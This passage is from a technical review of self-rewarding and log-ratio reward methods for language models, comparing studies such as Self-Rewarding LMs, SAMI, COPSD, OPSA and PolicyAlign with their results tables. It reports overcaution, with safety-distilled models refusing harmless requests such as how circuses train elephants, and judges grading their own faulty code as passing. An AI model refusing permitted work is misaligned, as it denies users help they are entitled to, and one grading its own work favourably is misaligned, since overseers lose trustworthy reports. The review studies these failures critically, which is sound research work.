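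| Contrastive answers from the same weak models | 48.0% | 36.7% |

The order stayed the same with GPT-5 as the judge, so the log-ratio tracked quality to some extent here. But it had three advantages that a prompted score on an existing dataset lacks: the weak models generated all the text it guided, the mask excluded improbable tokens, and DPO had fitted the ratio to a reward model's choices among the weak model's own answers.

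### Weighting the ratio by probability

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) also found a problem with nonsense tokens in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, while studying how the values of Llama models differ from those of Gemma models. They treated the log-ratio between the two as a reward and scored all of the about 85,500 tokens that the two vocabularies share as one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The raw ratio was large for junk tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer.

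They therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

In the invented example, with q for the strong model and p for the weak one, this gives 0.22 for the correct word, −0.20 for the repeated word and 0.0002 for the nonsense token. The nonsense token has the largest ratio, but its small weight makes its score negligible. In text the model generates itself, sampling has a similar effect because improbable tokens rarely appear.

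To test the score, Christian and colleagues trained a Gemma model to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". They checked which of eight measures ranked those ten words at the top when comparing the model before and after training. With the same chat format as in training, four measures ranked all ten at the top, including the weighted score and a raw ratio that treated every log-probability below −10 as −10. The raw ratio without a floor did not, and a floor of −20 was too low to work.

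The floor may be more useful than the weighting for scoring answers. It gives any finished text a finite score, and it reduces the difference for "NetMessage" from 10.6 to zero. If a harmful answer from another source uses words that both prompts make improbable, the weighting shrinks the most important evidence about that answer along with the noise.

With the weighting in place, "Freedom" was the answer that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model. In the other direction, "Love" ranked second, behind the pair of asterisks that starts bold text. So the weighting removed the junk but kept a difference in formatting, because both models' formatting habits involve probable tokens. Style drift remains after this correction for the same reason.

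Christian and colleagues used the score to describe how two models differ, and the experiment with the ten words shows that it does this well. They scored possible one-word answers rather than texts that someone had written, and did not test whether the score measures quality.

### Grading finished texts

In *ContrastScore*, Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025) tried to use contrastive decoding to measure the quality of finished texts. They graded translations and news summaries by other systems and compared the grades with human ratings. They rejected the masked score because one token outside the mask rules out the whole text. They also objected to the raw ratio because it gives a token the same score whether both models assign it a probability of 0.9 or both assign it 0.1.

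Their own measure adds up, over the tokens,

log |P_strong − 0.1 × P_weak|

This measure barely contrasts the two models. If both give a token the probability p, the result is log(0.9p), almost the same as the token's ordinary log-probability. A log-ratio would cancel the shared probability and give 0.

Wang and colleagues compared the two on summaries. The table shows the correlation with human ratings of four qualities, for the larger model's log-probability alone and for both ways of adding a 3-billion-parameter model:

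| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B alone | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Llama log-ratio | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Llama ContrastScore | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 7B alone | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Qwen log-ratio | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Qwen ContrastScore | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

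Wang and colleagues conclude that the ratio does worse than a single model in all cases. That is true of the averages here, though for Qwen the gap is under 0.01. But with both model families, the ratio did better than the single model on coherence and slightly better on relevance. It did worse on fluency and on consistency with the article. One plausible reason is that both models assign higher probability to fluent text, so the subtraction removes much of the evidence of fluency.

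These correlations are well above zero, even though neither scoring model wrote the text. A log-ratio without a mask can therefore carry information about the quality of text from another source. But the contrast, as with Li and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, is between a larger and a smaller model, so a pair of prompts might not do as well.

In one of their translation examples, two English versions of a Chinese question differ only in the last word, which is "logo" in the version that people preferred and "product" in the other. The strong model gave "logo" a probability of 0.0005 and "product" 0.0028, while the weak model gave them 0.066 and 0.00006. The log-ratio therefore favors the worse translation by 8.8 because of that one word. ContrastScore ranks the translations correctly, but only because its absolute value counts the weak model's high probability in favor of "logo". The weak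 model ranked the two words better than the strong model did, which is the opposite of what contrastive decoding assumes.

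## Self-rewarding models and other ways for a model to grade its own answers

DLMA's title describes the method as self-rewarding, but researchers use that word for at least three different signals:

| Signal | What the model computes | What it assumes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal judge | A written grade or choice | The model can recognize quality and put it into a grade | A grading prompt and a model able to follow it |
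| Plain log-probability | How probable the answer is | Better answers are more probable | One model and no extra prompt |
| Log-ratio | How much more probable the answer is under one condition than under another | The two conditions differ mainly in quality | Two prompts, or a model before and after training |

The implicit reward belongs in the third row, and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reuses it to label data for training a model further. None of the three assumptions is about who wrote the answer, though each may hold better for some texts than others.

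### A judge that labels its own training data

The judge version comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with highly ranked human answers, plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Then they ran a loop:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each.
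3. The same model grades every answer out of 5. It does this three times, and the average counts.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades become a pair for DPO, unless the grades are equal.

In the loop, the model therefore grades only its own text. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 9.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo before the loop, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues say may explain part of the gain. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning.

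Yuan and colleagues tested the model's judging ability on answers from the Open Assistant dataset, which people had written and ranked. The model's grades matched the human ranking for 65.1% of pairs before training on grading examples and 78.7% afterwards. Two rounds of the loop raised this to 80.4% and then 81.7%. A judge can therefore reach about 80% on human-written answers, whereas DLMA's pair score reached that level only on generated pairs. The comparison is loose because Yuan and colleagues used a much larger model and different questions. Most of the improvement also came from the grading examples, which they had selected to match human rankings in the same dataset.

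They didn't measure how often the judge is right about the model's own answers, which are the only ones it grades in the loop. The wording of the grading prompt also matters a great deal. With their prompt, the judge put 65.1% of pairs in the human order, compared with only 26.6% for another five-point prompt that laid out the grades as a multiple choice. Guessing would score higher than 26.6%, so ties probably counted as errors.

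### When two self-rewards disagree

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that such loops level off quickly because they train the model to answer but not to judge. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lends this some support. A model trained with DPO has two self-rewards, its verbal judge and its implicit reward, and the study compared them over three rounds of the loop with Mistral 7B. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, even though the model had written all of the answers itself.

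This doesn't mean that both rewards are useless. If the judge is right with probability a, the implicit reward is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

of pairs. When a is 0.5, this is 0.5 whatever b is, so one useless reward is enough. Here the useless one was probably the judge. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels, Mistral 7B's judge was right only about 50% of the time, and the implicit reward did better.

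Zhou and colleagues then added a penalty for disagreement to the training, and applied DPO only to pairs on which the two rewards agreed. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length:

| Source of the labels | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Judge and implicit reward, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

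Agreement can filter out mistakes. If the two rewards are right 60% and 70% of the time and err independently, they are right on 78% of the pairs where they agree. The filter fails when both rewards make the same error, such as overrating long answers, so Zhou and colleagues added a length correction. In the last round, the full method raised the win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%. It still reached 22.7% without the penalty and 22.4% without selecting pairs. Removing both at once would show more clearly how much of the gain depends on agreement.

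Longer answers may also explain much of the original loop's improvement. With a stronger starting model, Mistral 7B Instruct, three rounds of judging nearly doubled the length of the answers and raised the ordinary win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

### Rewarding an answer for being likely

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of why such loops succeed. Their reward, however, is the second signal in the table, the answer's log-probability under the current model:

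r(y) = log π(y)

They cite experiments in which this reward outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But Yuan and colleagues used a different reward, so the theory explains their loop only if the judge's grades behave like log-probabilities.

In DPO's formula for the best new model, this reward turns the factor e^(r/β) into π(y)^(1/β), so

new probability of y ∝ π(y)^(1 + 1/β).

Each ideal round thus raises every probability to a power above 1, which makes likely answers likelier and the rest rarer. Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and that β is 1, so that each round squares the probabilities before rescaling them:

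| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Melbourne | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The model started out right 30% of the time and ends up right 2% of the time. If Canberra had started at 50%, the same arithmetic would have taken it to 98%. The ideal loop moves the accuracy of sampled answers toward the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer, but it never changes which answer is most likely. This can improve a model whose most likely answer is usually right, which may be why the reward works on some reasoning tasks.

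Fu and colleagues ask how reliably this works when each round has only n sampled pairs. Let y* be the model's most likely answer to a question, and let κ₀ be the average of 1/π(y*) for the starting model, which is large when that model is unsure. After T rounds, the share of questions on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

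leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The result rests on three assumptions:

- The models that training can reach include the ideal updated one.
- No model in any round gives its top answer to any question a probability below c, which is above zero.
- The top answer always leads the runner-up by at least γ in log-probability, and γ is above zero.

Fu and colleagues interpret the second term in the brackets as the harm from starting with a weak model. This term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so they conclude that repeated rounds let weak models recover. They also prove that a single round can fail badly when κ₀ is large.

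But the bound gives little support to this conclusion. The constant c covers the starting model too, so at the start neither 1/π(y*) nor its average κ₀ can exceed 1/c. The second term therefore can't exceed the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound, however many there are. The bound is also far too loose to be useful for long answers. If the most likely answer to some question has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, c is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even with γδ equal to 1, the bound on the share of failures then stays above 100% until n passes 50 trillion.

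The larger problem is that "failure" here means a lack of confidence, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer, such as Sydney, fully meets the guarantee. Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", and no later step adds an outside standard of quality.

### More consistent, but no better at moral judgment

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model on its own grades and measured consistency separately from quality. The reward comes from a verbal judge, and a model counts as consistent if it gives the same verdict when two options swap places. The experiment tests whether a self-graded model that becomes more consistent also becomes better, though it doesn't test the theorem directly.

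The study used 156 moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature. A logic solver checked that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A Gemma-4 model with about 4 billion effective parameters argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, writing eight arguments for each. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments earned reward for winning comparisons and were penalized for being longer than the others.

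De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the result on three existing benchmarks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

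The model became firmer without becoming more accurate. A larger Gemma model that regraded the answers also found the rise in accepted framing.

A judge's accuracy on human text may not predict what a model will learn when the judge grades the model's own text. This judge had done fairly well beforehand on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. About two-thirds of the time, it made the same choice whichever argument came first, and 78.5% of those choices agreed with human raters, rising to 93.3% where the raters' preference was strongest. But when it graded the model's own arguments, it favored those with words such as "must" and "should", and the model learned to use them more.

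Nobody rated the trained model's arguments, so the arguments may have improved even though the moral judgments didn't. No run used a fixed outside judge either, so the problem may come from rewarding good arguments rather than from letting the model grade itself.

### One model's likelihood as another model's reward

Likelihood rewards don't seem to require text that the model wrote itself. Plain log-probability can even be less reliable on a model's own answers than on another model's, because a model tends to generate answers to which it assigns high probability, so its mistakes tend to have high probability too.

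Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured this using perplexity, which is computed from the average log-probability per token and rises as the text becomes less predictable. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a second model's perplexity separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty about each token. When OLMo 7B answered, its own perplexity gave 0.60 and Qwen 7B's gave 0.90. The second model's advantage depends on the task. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, Llama-3 8B's own perplexity gave 0.89 and Qwen 7B's gave 0.77.

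Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, turned the signal into a reward. A small model, the generator, writes several answers, and a frozen model, the verifier, scores them by

average over tokens of log P_verifier(token | question, earlier tokens).

In practice, Gorbett and Shirazi compared the scores token by token across the answers. The verifier was an instruction-tuned Gemma, and the six generators each had about half a billion to one billion parameters. Two AI judges preferred the trained generator to its starting version in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, with ties counting as half. Gorbett and Shirazi say their method matches DPO on an OLMo model, but it won only 44.0% of the comparisons with DPO. The sampling error with 805 questions is below 2 points, so the method clearly lost, though not by much, and it used no preference labels.

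They also trained one generator, Qwen2.5 0.5B, with different verifiers:

| Verifier | Win rate against the untrained generator |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% |
| The generator's own starting model | 63.0% |
| Best Gemma verifier | 70.0% |

Likelihood under another model worked better as a reward than likelihood under the generator itself, so the model that scores the text doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. Some of the gain doesn't depend on what the verifier learned in training, since even a verifier with random weights helped. The untuned Llama generator won just 55.0% of comparisons against its starting version, and this could be the same effect, since there was no random-weights run for Llama.

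The generator improves largely because it becomes more like the verifier. For the summed version of the reward, with G for the generator and V for the verifier,

average reward = −H(G) − KL(G, V),

where H(G) is the average of −log G(y), a measure of how varied the generator's answers are. Training therefore pulls the generator toward text that the verifier would be likely to write, and makes its answers less varied. Quality comes in because the verifier is the better model.

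A contrast between two prompts, however, has no variety term in its average over the generator's answers, which is KL(G, negative) − KL(G, positive). Unlike the contrast, cross-model entropy subtracts nothing and gets its direction from a stronger model instead of from the wording of two prompts. So its success on text from other sources doesn't show that "be harmless" and "be harmful" would work there too.

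Fluent text can also have a high probability and be false. One generator correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia before and after training, but the trained version added the false claims that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast.

### Judges and familiar text

Verbal judges, which read an answer instead of measuring how predictable it is, can have this problem too. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language models rate low-perplexity text higher than people do, whether or not the models wrote it. Part of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may therefore be a preference for familiar wording.

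Taste can't explain why a model prefers its own answers when they have checkable faults. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether code passed specific tests, and looked only at tests that the code had failed. Eight of the 12 were significantly more likely to say that their own code had passed than that unrelated models' code had. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely. Its rare mistakes are harder to spot than other models', which inflates that figure, but the ratio was still between 5 and 12 on tests that both GPT-5's code and a comparable rival's code had failed.

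Pombal and colleagues also checked whether familiarity explains the bias. Even among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own faulty code. The ratio was 1.88 when the judge identified the code as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. Recognizing the author seems to matter on this task, in addition to familiar wording.

Models don't always favor their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favored their own answers, 9 marked them down, and 3 showed little bias either way. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges graded selections made by themselves or by other models, with all differences in writing style removed. Their self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the quality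 of the selections and each judge's strictness.

These biases matter most when a judge compares answers from different sources. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, one model writes all four answers, so a fixed bonus for its own text cancels out. But a bonus for familiar wording would still affect the ranking, because some of the answers are more typical of the model than others. A judge with that bias would partly reward log-probability, so training on its scores would strengthen the model's habits along with its better answers.

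## Training on ratios between written principles

A model trained to raise a log-ratio on its own answers can do so through any difference between the prompts, including style. SAMI (self-supervised alignment with mutual information) trains a model so that its answers under different written principles, including harmful opposites, become easier to tell apart. Several safety methods from 2026 instead train a model to answer without any special prompt as it would under a safety prompt. They compare a prompted model with an unprompted one, so they test DLMA's helpful-minus-harmful score only indirectly.

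### How SAMI matches answers to principles

In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) have a language model write principles and their opposites. For dialogue, one principle is to give detailed answers, and its opposite is to give vague ones. Another is to suggest alternatives to harmful requests, and its opposite is to answer everything and disregard ethics and law. Combining these gives four sets of principles, called constitutions in the paper.

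The model answers each question under two of the sets, and the software computes each answer's log-probability under both. In this invented example, set A asks for careful answers and set B for uncensored ones:

| | Answer written under A | Answer written under B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under A | −40 | −46 |
| Log-probability under B | −43 | −45 |

With A as the positive prompt, the prompt log-ratios are +3 and −1, and the pair score is 4. Under the coin-toss reading, these log-ratios give A's answer a 95% chance of having come from A and B's answer a 73% chance of having come from B. SAMI trains the model to raise both percentages.

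The quantity behind this is mutual information, which measures how much an answer reveals about the set that produced it. For a question x, with answer yⱼ written under set cⱼ, Fränken and colleagues use the bound

mutual information ≥ average over j of log [P(yⱼ | cⱼ, x) / average over k of P(yⱼ | cₖ, x)],

where the right-hand side is itself an average over many sampled tables. The table above contributes 0.51. With two sets the ceiling is log 2, or 0.69, which a table reaches when each answer is impossible under the other set.

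The loss also compares the two answers under the same set. Under A, A's answer leads by 6, which is nearly perfect. Under B, B's answer trails by 2 and gets only a 12% share, because A's answer is more probable under both sets. The derivation of this half of the loss assumes that the two answers are equally probable when the set is unknown. When they aren't, the comparison brings back the effects of ordinary wording and length that the log-ratio is supposed to cancel.

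Swapping the names A and B leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in it identifies A as the good set. Training should make the model more careful under A and more uncensored under B, so whoever writes the prompt when the model is used chooses between these behaviors. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help train models to follow harmful principles.

The loss also doesn't measure whether the text is good. Subtracting 20 from all four log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so training can widen the gaps while making both answers less probable, and the lost probability moves to text nobody has sampled. Fränken and colleagues warn that a model trained for too long can forget what it knew and produce "gibberish". They guard against this mainly by training very little. Each of three rounds restarts from the original model, and the last round takes only six gradient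 steps.

### What SAMI's win rates measure

Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and compared it with the original on 250 helpfulness questions and 250 harmful ones. Both versions had the helpful and harmless principles in their prompts. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer in 66% of the helpfulness comparisons and 77% of the harmlessness ones. Against Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, the figures were 54% and 57%. The sampling error is about 3 points, so the 54% could be due to chance.

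These rates include a correction for length, because the trained answers were longer and GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. Fränken and colleagues computed one win rate for comparisons where the trained model's answer was longer and another for the rest, then averaged the two. A model that wins 80% of the time when its answer is longer and 50% otherwise gets 65%, even if nearly all its answers are longer. The correction doesn't distinguish a slightly longer answer from one three times as long.

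GPT-4's instructions matter more than length here. It was told to choose the answer that better followed the principles, which is close to what SAMI trains for and isn't the same as choosing the better answer. For example, when asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the trained model opens by thanking the user and promises a "detailed and insightful recipe", repeating two adjectives from the helpful principle, but its recipe is hardly more detailed than the original model's. When asked for pranks with a pen, the original model refuses and the trained one offers five harmless ideas. The second answer is more helpful, although its fifth idea repeats the first and it begins by citing "the constitution".

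The method also works for arbitrary styles. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama-3 70B to summarize Reddit posts under principles that included writing like a pirate and using emojis. The trained model beat the original in 60% of comparisons on principles from training and 63% on new ones. Letting the model reason before summarizing raised these win rates to 68% and 67%.

In *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, Govande (2025) compared Llama-3.1 8B models trained with SAMI, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning, testing how well they followed the principles separately from how good their answers were. When GPT-4 saw the principles, it preferred SAMI to DPO 57.5% of the time. When it judged the same kind of comparison without them, every win rate among the three models was between 49% and 51%. On this evidence, SAMI teaches a model to follow the principles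 in its prompt but doesn't make its answers better in general.

Govande's experiment also shows that a model's own text isn't always the best training material. The base model's answers gave too weak a signal, so he used answers from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two models are closely related, but the stronger contrast between principles mattered more than whether the text came from the model being trained.

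### Training a model to match its prompted self

On-policy self-distillation replaces the contest between principles with a fixed target. The model answers a question without the safety prompt. A copy of it then reads the same answer with the safety prompt in place and gives its own probability for each token. The training signal for a token is

log P(token | safety prompt, question, earlier tokens) − log P(token | question, earlier tokens).

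This is a prompt log-ratio with an empty negative prompt, taken one token at a time. The sum of these log-ratios, averaged over the model's own answers, is −KL(model, prompted copy), which is at most zero, so training can raise it only until the model matches the prompted copy. This limit removes SAMI's incentive to push the distributions ever further apart, but matching the copy also means that the model should learn everything the safety prompt changes, including length and tone.

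In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to behave as it does when given a safety constitution can badly damage its helpfulness. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which accepts images and text, and had AI judges compare it with the original on BeaverTails-V, a set of questions with images. The trained model won 64.5% of the safety comparisons but only 25.0% of the helpfulness ones. An unchanged model would score 50% on both.

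The answers became shorter and less varied, with fewer explanations and more stock refusals. When a user asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why people consider them abusive, but the trained model began by refusing to help. Little of the trained model's wording came from the constitution, so copying the prompt doesn't explain the change. Wen and colleagues trace the change to the prompted copy, whose answers are already short and cautious.

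The choice of KL divergence makes this worse. If the model gives an explanatory phrase a probability of 0.3 and the prompted copy gives it 0.01, the signal is −3.4, a strong push against the phrase even if it is harmless. Wen and colleagues also offer a geometric theory in which pressure toward safety also affects expressiveness. The theory predicts shorter answers only if the safety and expressiveness directions conflict. The derivation assumes that they do, so it describes the trade-off more than it explains it. The constitution may not be the only cause, because training against a copy given a reference answer instead of the constitution cut the helpfulness win rate further, to 14.4%.

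### Correcting the prompted copy

To counter style drift, Wen and colleagues' method, COPSD, retrains the prompted copy before using it as a target. Some training examples pair the constitution with the model's ordinary answers to general questions, so that the constitution no longer changes how the copy answers them. Others use safe answers from stronger models, which the original model rewrites in its own style. The researchers then select from these rewritten answers to match the original model's usual lengths.

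To isolate its effect, they kept the training questions the same and changed only the prompted copy. In the table, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL show win rates against the original model, and the other tests show the share of safe answers:

| Test | Original model | Trained to match the ordinary prompted copy | Trained to match the retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V, safety | 50.0% | 65.7% | 77.8% |
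| BeaverTails-V, helpfulness | 50.0% | 22.2% | 81.3% |
| SPA-VL, safety | 50.0% | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| SPA-VL, helpfulness | 50.0% | 21.0% | 76.7% |
| SIUO, safety | 68.9% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| VLGuard, safety | 70.4% | 92.6% | 81.1% |

Most of the lost helpfulness was therefore avoidable. However, safety fell on the last two tests, so some of the earlier safety probably came from blanket caution. The gains don't come from the wording of the constitution alone, because the retrained copy also learned from stronger models.

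The helpfulness figures may also be biased, because the two judges, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen model, supplied some of the safe answers used for retraining, and models can score their own outputs too highly. Rewriting the answers should weaken that bias but may not remove it.

One of Wen and colleagues' examples suggests that excessive caution remains. A user asks whether an object in a picture could promote drug use. The original model correctly identifies an anarchist symbol unrelated to drugs. The COPSD model calls it a sticker or label that might be a drug, and tells the user not to touch it and to consider calling poison control. This answer is worse than the original model's, although Wen and colleagues present it as better.

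### Choosing the prompt that changes most

If a safety prompt barely changes the model, there is little for training to copy. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore choose prompts by their flip rate, the share of harmful questions on which adding the prompt turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. (They are not the group behind the theory of self-rewarding.) Their method, OPSA, shows the copy the chosen prompt on harmful questions and a prompt telling it to help and not refuse on harmless ones, so the labels on the questions determine which behavior is taught.

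They compared a mild instruction to refuse harmful requests with a much stricter one, which forbids safer alternatives and academic discussion and demands "a brief, clear refusal only". Three small models trained on 96 harmful questions and varying numbers of harmless ones:

| Model | Prompt | Flip rate | Harmful answers after training | Harmless requests refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
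| Qwen3 0.6B | Mild | 11% | 73% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Strict | 78% | 5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Mild | 19% | 42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Strict | 66% | 9% | 19.0% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Mild | 9% | 76% | 4.1% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Strict | 54% | 35% | 16.5% |

A higher flip rate clearly goes with more safety. But these averages from the appendix contradict Fu and colleagues' claim that it brings no corresponding rise in needless refusals. The refusal rates varied a lot between runs, but the averages rose for all three models, and they also rose on a second test of harmless requests. The flip rate doesn't measure this because it only counts harmful questions, so a prompt that made the model refuse everything would get the highest possible score.

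In the larger runs, OPSA was compared with fine-tuning on the model's own safe answers. On average across five models, OPSA's harmful share of answers was 4.7 points lower, its refusals of harmless requests were 2.9 points lower, and its reasoning scores were 3.0 points higher. But Qwen3 1.7B still went from refusing none of one set of harmless requests to refusing 21% of them. The strict prompt also rules out offering safer alternatives, so success on a harmful question means a bare refusal, which would be a poor answer under SAMI's harmless principle.

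### PolicyAlign and the difference between answering and helping

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, start from a written safety policy and have a strong model invent requests that violate it. They keep the requests with the highest sensitivity score:

average log-probability per token of the model's ordinary answer − the same average for its answer under the policy.

The model scores both answers without seeing the policy. Unlike a prompt log-ratio, this holds the context fixed and changes the answer. A high score means the policy leads to text the model would be unlikely to write without it, which may reflect odd wording as easily as greater safety. Still, filtering requests by this score worked better than choosing them at random. With Qwen2.5 7B, the share of attacks that failed was 88% rather than 74% on one set of adversarial requests, and 84% rather than 72% on another.

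After filtering, the model trains to match a copy that sees the policy. The table compares the result with simply putting the policy in the prompt. The harmless requests are ones that look unsafe at first glance:

| Model | Version | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | Original | 19.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Policy in the prompt | 8.2% | 68.8% |
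| Llama-3.2 3B | PolicyAlign | 4.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 23.9% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Policy in the prompt | 7.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | PolicyAlign | 3.0% | 90.4% |

The trained models are safer than the prompted ones and refuse fewer harmless requests. Wu and colleagues suggest that training captures the intent of the policy better than prompting does. A simpler explanation for the fewer refusals is that the invented requests are all harmful, so training never directly teaches the model to copy the policy's caution on harmless ones.

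Scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics stayed about the same. The method also worked with policies for law, finance and medicine. On one set of financial questions, the average harmfulness rating fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, while the model still answered over 99% of harmless requests.

However, a model can comply with a request and still give a short, unhelpful answer. Wen and colleagues' model lost half of its helpfulness wins, while the share of safe requests it answered on VLGuard rose from 95.0% to 96.6%. Neither PolicyAlign nor OPSA reports a comparison of how helpful the answers to ordinary requests are, so a similar drop in helpfulness could have gone unnoticed in both.

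### How much of the signal concerns safety

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026; a different group from DLMA's) examined which tokens produce the difference between a model and its safety-prompted copy. About 8% of tokens account for 80% of the total KL divergence. Of those tokens, 71% had no obvious connection to safety, and they carried 52% of the subset's divergence. They included punctuation, function words and changes of phrasing that don't affect whether the model refuses or complies. This is a direct measurement of style drift, as far as a classification based on single words can detect it.

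They then trained only on tokens that mark a turn toward caution, such as "Wait", "check" or "illegal", and shortened the answers used for training. Qwen3 1.7B handled 91.2% of harmful requests safely, compared with 83.5% when trained on all tokens. Its needless refusals fell from 6.8% to 6.2%, and its reasoning scores rose by 1.2 points. On a 7-billion-parameter model, safe handling rose from 75.6% to 96.1%, but needless refusals also rose, from 5.4% to 14.6%.

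Training Qwen3 1.7B only on supposedly irrelevant tokens, namely function words and punctuation, raised its safety score from 54.4% to 75.6%. Training on tokens that signal caution produced scores of up to 89.3%, but the gap is smaller than one would expect if the other tokens were irrelevant. A small word can change how a sentence continues, and training on it changes parameters that affect other words too. This makes it hard to separate style from safety by sorting tokens into lists.

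Liu and colleagues also had the prompted copy continue answers that the unprompted model had started. The copy steered an answer back to safety less often when the existing text was longer. Even a model told to be safe tends to continue a harmful answer that is well under way. That could weaken a prompt log-ratio on finished text, since the model may give the later harmful sentences about the same probability under either prompt. Most of the useful evidence would then come from the opening, and the rest of the answer would mainly add noise.

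## Correct and misleading hints on reasoning problems

The DLMA paper concluded that the pair score works when the scoring model wrote the text itself. Mathematics problems allow a stricter test of this conclusion because a program can check the answers. The model first solves a problem with no special prompt. It then computes the probability of each token in its solution twice, once with a helpful explanation in the prompt and once with a misleading one. The log-ratio of the two probabilities is the token's credit. Although the model scored only its own text, in one large experiment this credit distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones no better than guessing.

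In the usual outcome-based training for reasoning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and every token in a solution gets the same credit or blame. Plain DPO also treats a solution as a single unit. Researchers want a score for each token because it could assign blame to the tokens that contain the mistake.

### When the log-ratio equals credit for success

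Take a model partway through a solution, and let v be a possible next token. Among the continuations that end in a correct answer, v comes next with probability P(v | success). Among those that end in an incorrect answer, it comes next with probability P(v | failure). Bayes' rule gives

P(v | success) / P(v | failure) = [P(success | v) / P(failure | v)] × [P(failure) / P(success)],

and taking logarithms turns this into

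log P(v | success) − log P(v | failure) = log-odds of success after v − log-odds of success before v.

A token's log-ratio is then exactly the change it makes in the log-odds of success. In this invented example, the model has a 60% chance of success before it chooses between two tokens:

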